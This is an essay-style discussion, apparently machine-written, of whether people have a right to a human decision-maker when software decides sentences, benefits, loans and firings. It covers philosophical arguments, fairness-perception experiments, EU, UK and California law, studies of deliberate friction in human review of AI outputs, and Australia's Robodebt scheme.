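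So this ground supports demanding that arguments be able to change the outcome and that the stated reasons be the real ones. It supports demanding a human only if machines can't meet those conditions. Machines are most likely to fail when Daniel makes a new argument, for example that courts have misread the robbery statute for years. A machine trained on those courts' rulings may repeat the misreading. The argument might persuade a judge, but if it could also change a machine's decision, Daniel would need another reason to insist on a judge.

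### Mercy, and rules that fit a case badly

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, so they sometimes lead to the wrong result in cases the lawmaker didn't foresee. He described equity as correcting the law by deciding what the lawmaker would have decided if he had known about the case. He compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

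Suppose the law adds two years to a robber's sentence for carrying a knife. Daniel, a cook, committed a robbery with his work knives in a bag that he never opened. The extra two years fit the wording of the law but probably not its purpose. A good enough machine might recognise this. If it didn't, its error rate might not show the mistake, because that rate depends on who decided which answers were right. If the state graded the machine against the wording of the law, the extra two years would count as correct.

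Mercy goes further than equity. A merciful judge gives Daniel a lighter sentence than he deserves, even though the law fits his case, perhaps because his daughter is dying. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. Engineers could program a machine to shorten sentences for people with dying children. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that this would just be another rule, whereas mercy is a choice by someone entitled to be harsher.

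The discretion that lets judges show mercy also allows unfair treatment, as the racial gap in Kentucky's bail overrides suggests. A defendant who gets a stern judge might reasonably prefer a machine that treats everyone alike.

A state could keep mercy without having a human decide every case. A machine could set the sentence, and a person could have the power to reduce it but not increase it, much as a president or governor can pardon someone. That person could still favour some prisoners over others, but only by shortening their sentences. Mercy is therefore a better argument for a human who can step in afterwards than for a human judge.

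### Judgement by someone who could be in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their objection to machine judges would apply however well the machines performed. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror who convicts a defendant lives under the same law and can think that she might have been in his place.

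*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that this ideal serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be to restrain judges, since people are less likely to impose a cruel punishment that they could one day face. An AI judge with no inclination to be cruel may not need that restraint.

But someone still has to decide how severe the machine should be, and that person may never expect to be judged by it. The role-reversal argument could then apply to the people who write the machine's rules. Its requirement would be met, at least in part, if the machine also judged legislators and its own designers.

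Human judges don't always meet the ideal either. A judge with a secure salary who hears appeals about unemployment benefits is unlikely ever to claim them. The ideal is very easy to meet if it's enough that she could in theory lose her job and need benefits. But if she has to face a serious chance of it, many human judges would fail, and the argument would support using juries or panels of ordinary people instead of professional judges.

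### Dignity and decisions to kill

The dignity objection is that a machine can't understand what it takes from a person. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines shouldn't have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality.

This is different from Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly take the blame. Even if a commander accepted full responsibility for everything an autonomous weapon did, the weapon would still kill a man because sensor readings matched a profile, without anyone having considered whether he in particular should die.

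But soldiers who fire artillery at a position on a map don't consider each person there either. Someone who accepts the dignity objection could condemn much of this killing too, but the objection would then apply to all thoughtless killing, by people or machines, and a human signature wouldn't be enough to answer it. If the officers who described the Lavender system are right, humans approved the men it marked as targets but gave each of them very little consideration.

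The objection is most convincing when someone plans to kill an identified person and has time to think about it, as with a death sentence or a strike on a named target far from any fighting. It is weaker for Daniel, who is losing six years rather than his life. It is weaker still for a benefit claimant, who may feel more respected by a prompt, correct payment than by a sympathetic interview in three weeks.

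### A right to a good machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision. His 2020 article remains the most systematic treatment of the question, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate overall, protect people's interest in taking part in decisions and getting reasons for them, make the state treat people as individuals, or prevent harm to others. He concludes that none of these justifies it in general. He has a much lower opinion of human judges than most defenders of the right do, and writes that their discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects".

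He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, about 20% of the defendants given a 20% chance of reoffending should reoffend. Under this right, Daniel could demand that the instrument work properly, but not that its decision be correct.

One argument for this approach is that individual appeals can make things worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical example in which software grades students and most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students get grades that are too low. A hundred families appeal, but only ten of the grades they challenge are too low. Human reviewers correct eight of those ten and wrongly raise 15 of the other 90. The number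 of wrong grades rises from 20 to 27, and the gains go mainly to families who know how to complain.

Calibration alone is too weak a standard. If 20% of all defendants reoffend, a program that gives every defendant a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Huq wants the right he proposes to cover due process, privacy and discrimination as well, so a court applying it would also have to consider how well the program distinguishes between people and whether it works equally well for different groups.

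Daniel would also struggle to use the right by himself, because one wrong sentence doesn't show that a machine is badly calibrated. He would need records of thousands of other cases, which the state holds. Huq's approach would also lose useful information if it replaced individual hearings completely. A claimant's letter proving that she was laid off may be the first sign that an employer's reports are wrong. An agency could hear her case and also use it as a reason to check the whole system.

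### How fair people think a machine judge is

People are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair, so what ordinary people consider fair matters in practice, even though it doesn't settle whether Daniel has a right to a human judge. Chen and colleagues tested attitudes to machine judges in two experiments, both before chatbots like ChatGPT existed.

In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 Americans read about a man called John who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and was always refused. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

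Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average. The gap wasn't significantly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, even though the sentence carried much higher stakes and required a moral judgement.

The second experiment had 5,086 participants and used only the bail case. Participants rated the algorithm 0.58 points lower on fairness than the judge. A hearing raised the average rating by 0.29 points, and an intelligible decision raised it by 0.30. Participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

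That comparison is rather favorable to the machine, because people also thought better of a human judge who held a hearing or decided in a way they could follow, as the table shows. The ratings come from Chen and colleagues' published regression results.

| Bail procedure | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
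| Decision easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

The gap was slightly larger with these improvements than without them, though the differences could easily be due to chance. A hearing before a machine would therefore help most in courts whose human judges have no time for hearings. It wouldn't make a machine seem as fair as a judge who already listens and explains.

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out why people thought the algorithm was less fair. They estimate that doubts about its accuracy account for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. The belief that it understood John less well accounts for 12%, and the belief that he had less of a voice for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't test. But they suggest that many people who object to a machine judge doubt it would be as accurate as a human judge, even though the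 researchers had described both as highly accurate. Some of that opposition might fade if Daniel's machine built up a good public record.

Participants were judging John's case and might feel differently about their own. In Chao and Choi's study, participants imagined losing a dispute of their own and found the AI fairer than their manager, but they weren't comparing it with an unknown judge.

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, kept the decisions the same and changed only who supposedly made them. They showed 179 online workers ten loan applicants, one at a time, with a prediction of whether each would repay. About half the workers thought a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest thought a statistical model had. After each prediction, the workers learned whether the applicant had repaid. Four of the ten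 predictions were wrong, all for applicants who had repaid.

Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst (d = −0.33) and harder to understand (d = −0.41), although they had seen the same facts and predictions. They were also less willing to have their own bank use it (d = −0.53). The two groups' ratings were similar until participants saw the first mistake, after which the model's ratings fell further below the analyst's. So people may say a decision is hard to understand partly because they don't trust the person or model that made it, and better explanations may not fix that.

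Among participants who saw all four mistakes made against women, the first mistake damaged the model's ratings much more than the analyst's. When the mistakes were split evenly between men and women, the difference could have been due to chance. Two people who had seen the analyst wrongly reject only women described the analyst as fair. The greater damage to the model's ratings seems to conflict with Bigman and others' finding that discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage, but people can think a program is unfair without being angry at it. Mok and colleagues' finding also needs to be confirmed in a larger study, because each of the four groups had only about 45 people.

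### What the law requires

None of the laws below makes the right to human involvement depend on whether a person would decide more accurately, so they could all require human involvement even when it adds errors. They differ in whether a person must be involved before the decision takes effect or only if someone complains.

| Law | Before the decision | Afterwards | What counts as real involvement |
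|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | A person must take part, unless an exception applies | Human review on request under the main exceptions | Authority and competence to change the result |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Oversight of the system, usually not approval of each case | No individual appeal | Ability to understand, reject and stop the system |
| UK, 2025 Act | Mostly optional, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Human review on request | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision |
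| California, SB 947 | Required for firing and discipline | Someone to contact for information | Checking the result against evidence |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* explains. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The article criticises the law for not explaining how to judge the quality of that later review. European regulators' guidance partly addresses this by requiring a reviewer who has the authority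 and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the agency could avoid the rule because it didn't refuse the loan, and the bank could avoid it because an employee had nominally reviewed and signed the refusal.

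In February 2025 the court ruled on the right to an explanation, in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that the credit agency had to explain intelligibly how it had actually used her data, and that giving her a formula wouldn't be enough. The agency might do this by telling her how different data would have changed the result. Daniel's lawyer would learn something similar by running his case again without the knife.

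In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The amendments to EU AI law that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal and didn't include this change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and courts. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. A human on the loop could often meet this requirement. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

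The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so it provides no protection in the cases where the dignity argument is strongest.

Daniel's case would fall outside the GDPR because a separate EU directive, with a similar rule, covers criminal justice. The AI Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but the final decision must remain with humans. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but doesn't itself ban automated final decisions.

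The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. For most significant decisions, they allow full automation as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result when judging this. The UK has moved from requiring human involvement before a decision, with exceptions, towards offering human review afterwards. As the Michigan cases showed, such review helps only people who realise that something has gone wrong and complain.

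Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. If an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

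Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025 because he thought its rules were too broad, Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom signed a separate law on the same day as SB 947 that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reported.

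SB 947 is more specific than the European laws about what a reviewer has to do. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags her as chronically absent. If a reviewer checks her file and finds she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's output to fire her.

But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one factor. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. If the timecards are wrong, a manager could check them carefully and still fire an employee for missing days she had worked.

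## How deliberate friction changes a decision

A law that requires a person to check a decision can't ensure that she checks it carefully. Organisations often try to encourage careful checking by making the decision slower or harder to take. Suppose a benefit office thinks its caseworkers approve fraud charges too readily. It could make them wait overnight before deciding on each charge, or confirm that they have read the claimant's account. It could also hide the software's verdict until they have written down their own, or require a two-page report for every charge to discourage them from bringing charges without enough thought.

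All four measures add friction, but each helps under different conditions. The overnight wait helps only if the caseworker was angry or rushed. The confirmation helps only if she would otherwise have overlooked the claimant's account. Hiding the verdict helps only if she can judge the case without it. The two-page report deters careless charges only if they aren't worth the effort of writing it. An office that picks the wrong measure may slow its decisions without improving them.

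### Letting an impulse pass

Sometimes a delay alone changes a decision, even if nobody uses the time. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, describe waiting periods as a way to cool "hot state" decisions, which people make on impulse but would know better than to make when calm.

The best-known evidence comes from American laws that make people wait, usually for a few days, before they can collect a handgun. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses changes in state laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%. Its analysis of a federal law that temporarily imposed a wait on some states from 1994 supports the same conclusion. A waiting period doesn't change who may own a gun, so a plausible explanation is that some buyers' anger passed before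 they got the gun.

The evidence is mixed. Ludwig and Cook studied the same federal law in 2000 and found no clear effect on homicides, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. The law also required background checks, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the wait.

Some official decisions may be impulsive in a similar way. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the less accurate judges became stricter after hearing about a violent crime in an unrelated case. If that reaction fades within days, a delay might improve their decisions, but the defendant would probably spend the delay in jail.

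Most people who approve a machine's output are bored or busy, not angry, and making them wait doesn't change that. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. The chatbot began answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The length of the wait made no clear difference to how people used it, such as how often they sent a new request.

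In one study, people who waited only two seconds for an AI's answers rated them less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer, although the same model wrote them all. Participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. An office that adds a pause to make its caseworkers more sceptical could therefore make the software more persuasive. The study didn't test whether longer waits helped people catch more errors, and some participants found the long waits frustrating or began to doubt that the system was reliable.

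### Bringing a neglected fact to mind

A required step can help when people know what to do but sometimes forget. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams had to stop at three points and confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether the patient had received antibiotics. The death rate fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients before the change to 0.8% of about 4,000 afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

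Ontario then brought in checklists across the province. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared death rates before and after the change, using more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error ran from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it almost certainly didn't halve deaths in Ontario.

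The first study had no comparison group, so other changes at the eight hospitals may explain part of the improvement. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent, and their teams may already have been doing most of what was on the list. The surgeon Lucian Leape wrote in an editorial published with the Ontario study that staff probably hadn't really used the checklist. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but a nurse can tick the box for antibiotics without looking at the chart.

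Antibiotics suit a checklist because a busy team can forget them, anyone can check whether the patient has had them, and there is still time to give them. A caseworker could use a similar item, such as "Does the file contain a layoff letter?" It's harder to write an item for a mistake nobody has anticipated.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried more open-ended questions. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. The control group only clicked "Proceed".

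The participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. They did significantly better than those who answered the what-if question, but their advantage over the control group could have been due to chance. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, however, the assumptions group's odds of an accurate verdict were less than half the control group's. Because the two analyses conflict, the paper's recommendation to ask about assumptions has less support than it seems to.

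Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, but it didn't make them better at finding errors. An office therefore shouldn't choose a step by asking caseworkers which one makes them think hardest.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Even experts find it hard to ignore an answer once they have seen it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions in the mammogram study mentioned earlier cut accuracy from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. An obvious remedy for this automation bias is to make people record their own judgement first.

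*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment on deliberate friction with 199 people. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to ask for the suggestion or wait for it. On average, people followed bad advice less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

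For several years, this was some of the main evidence that forcing people to think first makes them better at overseeing AI. A newer experiment with doctors was much less encouraging.

### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 medical students and doctors to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal: 18 final-year students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing.

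Each participant heard four blocks of ten recordings, and half the recordings in each block were abnormal. The AI's recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. The researchers added another warning sign to the last block by showing a picture of the sound from a different recording. Nobody told the participants that the AI was getting worse.

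A random half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened first, gave their own answer and said how confident they were. They then saw the recommendation, could replay the recording, and gave a final answer.

Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. After that they did better than the AI, but worse than doctors did without its advice.

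Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first offers reliable protection, but only weak evidence that it makes people perform worse. Although the effect of judging first differed significantly between blocks, the gap in the last block is uncertain when taken alone. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the margin of error runs from about two points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it.

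The doctors who judged first could still recognise abnormal hearts. The accuracy of their initial answers didn't clearly change from block to block, so by the end they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. But their confidence in those initial answers fell, and sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led the doctors to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

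That was a reasonable mistake given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor knows she is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. She would expect to disagree with the AI in 27% of cases, with the AI right in 24% and her right in only 3%. So when they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right about eight times out of nine. If she writes down her own answer, she can see that they disagree, but she can't tell from this that the AI has broken.

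A participant could notice that the AI had become less reliable by counting how often she disagreed with it. If the AI were as good as advertised, she would disagree about three times in ten recordings, but in the last block she would disagree seven or eight times. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline after the experiment, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

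A hospital's computers could count the disagreements instead. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor these systems centrally, because an individual doctor under time pressure can't easily notice a trend. The doctors' first answers would be useful for this even if the doctors later changed them.

In a real clinic, a doctor can talk to the patient and look at other test results, which could help, but she may also be tired and have other patients waiting. Few AI systems decline as quickly as the one in the experiment or end up wrong every time, and a subtler fault would probably be harder to notice. All participants went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may also have contributed to the results. The last block also contained mismatched pictures, and their effect can't be separated from that of the AI's errors.

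### Holding back part of the AI

Another way to protect independent thought is to delay only the part of the AI that does people's work for them. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Participants then judged, without AI, whether eight short passages represented the sources accurately and drew sound conclusions from them.

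One group had a chatbot that wrote text on request. Another had one that coached them from the start but wrote text for them only once their draft contained a position and an argument for it. A third group had no AI.

| | Chatbot writes on request | Chatbot coaches first | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time on the essay | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes | 22.6 minutes |
| Time judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 21.0 minutes |
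| Share of the essay copied from the chatbot | 47% | 27% | – |

People who had to start on their own spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay and made up the time when they judged the passages. But they weren't significantly more accurate, and average accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group. When they did spot a flaw, they were better at telling whether the passage had misreported the evidence or reasoned badly from it.

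Su and colleagues suggest that thinking about the subject early taught participants more about it, which made the later checking quicker. But the group without AI had to do all the thinking themselves and still took almost as long over the passages as the people whose chatbot wrote on request, which casts doubt on this explanation. The coaching may have mattered more than the delay.

A fourth group was meant to show whether waiting alone would have the same effect. Its members got the writing feature on the same schedule as people in the coaching group, regardless of what they themselves had written. They took 20.3 minutes to judge the passages, about three minutes longer than the coaching group. However, Su and colleagues recruited this group later rather than assigning people to it at random, and 34 of its 94 members never got the feature, 14 of them because of a software fault. It remains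 unclear whether earning access works better than waiting for it.

### Making a request cost something

Deliberate friction can improve decisions without making anyone think harder, by discouraging requests that are unlikely to succeed or that matter little to the people making them.

Suppose a benefit is worth $1,000 and applying takes $50 worth of effort. Someone with a 3% chance of qualifying can expect to gain only $30, so she won't apply. Someone with a 60% chance can expect $600, so she will. The office then has fewer weak claims to check, because people who are unlikely to qualify don't apply.

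*Self-Targeting* (Alatas et al., 2016) reports an experiment with an aid program in Indonesia. Recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply than where officials enrolled them automatically using the same test of what they owned, largely because better-off people expected to fail the test and did not apply. Making it slightly harder to apply did not improve targeting further.

The same form can be a much greater burden for one person than for another. If a claimant is seriously ill, filling it in might be as bad for her as losing $700, and she won't apply despite her 60% chance. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied areas where the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. The extra trouble disproportionately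 deterred people who would have qualified, so it was an administrative burden.

Requiring effort also works less well against anyone who can automate it. One person would need nearly 1,700 hours to fill in a ten-minute form 10,000 times. A fraud ring with software that completes the form spends almost no effort on each extra claim, while an honest claimant still spends ten minutes. Requiring caseworkers to write a two-page report has the same weakness if a chatbot can write it.

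### Where the effort goes

Some people respond to friction by looking for the easiest way past it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks to do with an ordinary chatbot, with six deliberately awkward ones, and with no AI. One of the awkward chatbots refused requests of fewer than 20 words. One participant got round this by adding strings of single letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had written earlier.

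Another design hid the answer unless the user held down four keys at once, which took both hands. A third showed the answer for 15 seconds at a time, and one participant described becoming preoccupied with the sudden loss of information instead of developing ideas. These designs demanded a lot of effort, but much of it went into operating the chatbot. Similarly, making a caseworker click through five screens to approve a refusal may not make them any more likely to read the file.

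Participants later remembered much more of what they had written with the chatbot that replied only with questions than with the ordinary chatbot. Their recall scores averaged 0.78 out of 1 with the questioning chatbot, 0.38 with the ordinary one and 0.88 without AI. But one participant, who already knew what to argue and only wanted supporting information, found the questions merely frustrating.

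All six designs made the tasks more work than the ordinary chatbot did. They also took longer, on average, than writing without AI. If an office needs this much friction to make people think about the software's output, it should check whether the software saves any time.

These chatbot experiments typically took participants about an hour, so the friction was still new to them. A caseworker who decides 60 claims a day would see the same confirmation box about 13,000 times a year. She will soon click it without thinking, and some of Ontario's checklists may have been filled in the same way.

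A step is harder to do by rote if the answer changes with each case. Instead of ticking "I have read the claimant's account", the caseworker could enter the date the claimant says the job ended. She would have to open the account to find the date, and might notice that the claimant mentions a layoff. The office could also test the step by dropping it in a random tenth of cases and having independent staff check a sample of decisions made with and without it. If the decisions are just as accurate without it, the step has probably become a formality and the office can remove it.

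### Friction only where the machine is unsure

An office can keep friction from becoming routine by using it less often. In one version of this approach, which Sargeant and colleagues call "selective friction", the reviewer always sees the machine's prediction, and a yellow flag appears when that prediction is uncertain. In the experiment on respiratory failure, by contrast, the system withheld uncertain predictions from clinicians.

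The flag depends on a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If a model gives a probability p that an applicant will repay a loan, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

The entropy of the model's prediction, measured in bits, is zero when the model is certain either way and highest, at one, when the predicted chance of repaying is 50%. If a bank sets the threshold at 0.81, it will flag nearly every applicant whose predicted chance is between 25% and 75%.

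The same threshold applies to everyone, but it may flag some groups more often than others. Suppose a bank has 9,000 applicants with long credit histories and 1,000 with short ones, perhaps because they are young or recently arrived in the country. The model's uncertainty exceeds the threshold for 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, so it flags 900 people with long histories and 400 with short ones. The second group makes up a tenth of the applicants but receives almost a third of the flags and, if each flag adds a day's wait, almost a third of the added delay.

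A flag can change the decision too. Suppose the model leans towards approval for half of the flagged applicants in each group, and loan officers turn down 20% of those because the flag makes them nervous. Because of the flag, 90 people with long histories (1% of that group) and 40 people with short ones (4%) lose a loan. The officers treat flagged applicants from both groups the same way, but people with short histories are four times as likely to lose a loan.

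Sargeant and colleagues consider this the most troubling outcome of selective friction. The uncertainty is about the model's prediction, but an officer can easily count it against the applicant, much as the clinicians may have misread missing predictions.

In British law, such a pattern could be indirect discrimination if it disadvantages a group that the Equality Act 2010 protects, such as people of a particular race or age. The bank would then have to show that the flags were a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing wrong refusals. Sargeant and colleagues think flags would be easier to defend than withheld predictions, because the officer keeps all the information and every applicant goes through the same process. They base this legal argument on hypothetical cases and leave open whether flags improve decisions.

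They also point out that some of the uncertainty may be avoidable. A model can be badly calibrated for one group even if its probabilities are right for the population overall. Fixing the calibration would remove some flags without asking anything of the applicants, so a bank should try it first.

For the remaining cases, giving the reason for the flag would help. If the officer sees "only eight months of credit history", she can ask for something that would settle the doubt, such as a record of rent payments. With only "uncertain" to go on, she has no way to resolve it and may refuse the loan to be safe. But even when the flag gives a reason, the applicant has to find two years of rent records, which the bank would never ask of someone with a long credit history.

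## Friction as a limit on mass error and on official power

A loan officer who stops to ask for rent records may make a better decision on that application. The time she spends also limits how many applications the bank can get wrong in a week, whether or not she is good at her job.

The number of people harmed by a faulty rule equals the number of cases handled each week, multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the number of weeks before someone stops the rule. For example, a benefit agency might adopt a rule that produces a false debt in 30% of cases and goes unstopped for six months. If each case takes hours of staff time and the agency gets through 400 a week, it will send out about 3,100 false debts. If software handles 20,000 cases a week under the same rule, the agency will send out 156,000.

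Using staff to process cases may also shorten those six months. Officers who handle the files talk to angry claimants and to each other, and a manager who pays overtime for a rule that keeps losing on appeal has a reason to ask why. When software processes extra cases at no cost, a bad rule doesn't strain the budget. Software does leave records, but they help only if someone searches them for patterns.

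### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023.

The department compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual earnings in tax records. If a recipient hadn't explained a difference, it spread the annual figure evenly over the period, much as Michigan's agency had done with quarterly wages. A student who worked for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits, would appear to have hidden earnings.

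The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

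Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed that the result matched her real income, according to an excerpt from the commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) noted that a compliance officer had previously handled every investigation. Under the new scheme, averaging applied automatically unless the recipient supplied better information, and the department aimed to run most cases online with little or no staff involvement. Information Age reported that the department planned to make as many interventions in a week as it had usually made in a year.

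The recipient then had to disprove the debt, often by finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia noted that the department had legal power to demand those documents itself. As in Michigan, the person accused had to do most of the work. Extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) describe how the department used debt collectors and took money from tax refunds when people couldn't disprove a debt.

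The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that it recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The government lost in court over the scheme in 2019 and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year.

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the system could only apply its coded rules, which stayed in place until a person changed them.

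Critics had attacked the scheme publicly by the end of 2016, but the department kept using averaging for almost three more years. This strengthens the case for friction in one way, because if each debt had still taken an officer's time, the department would have reached far fewer people while its leaders weren't listening.

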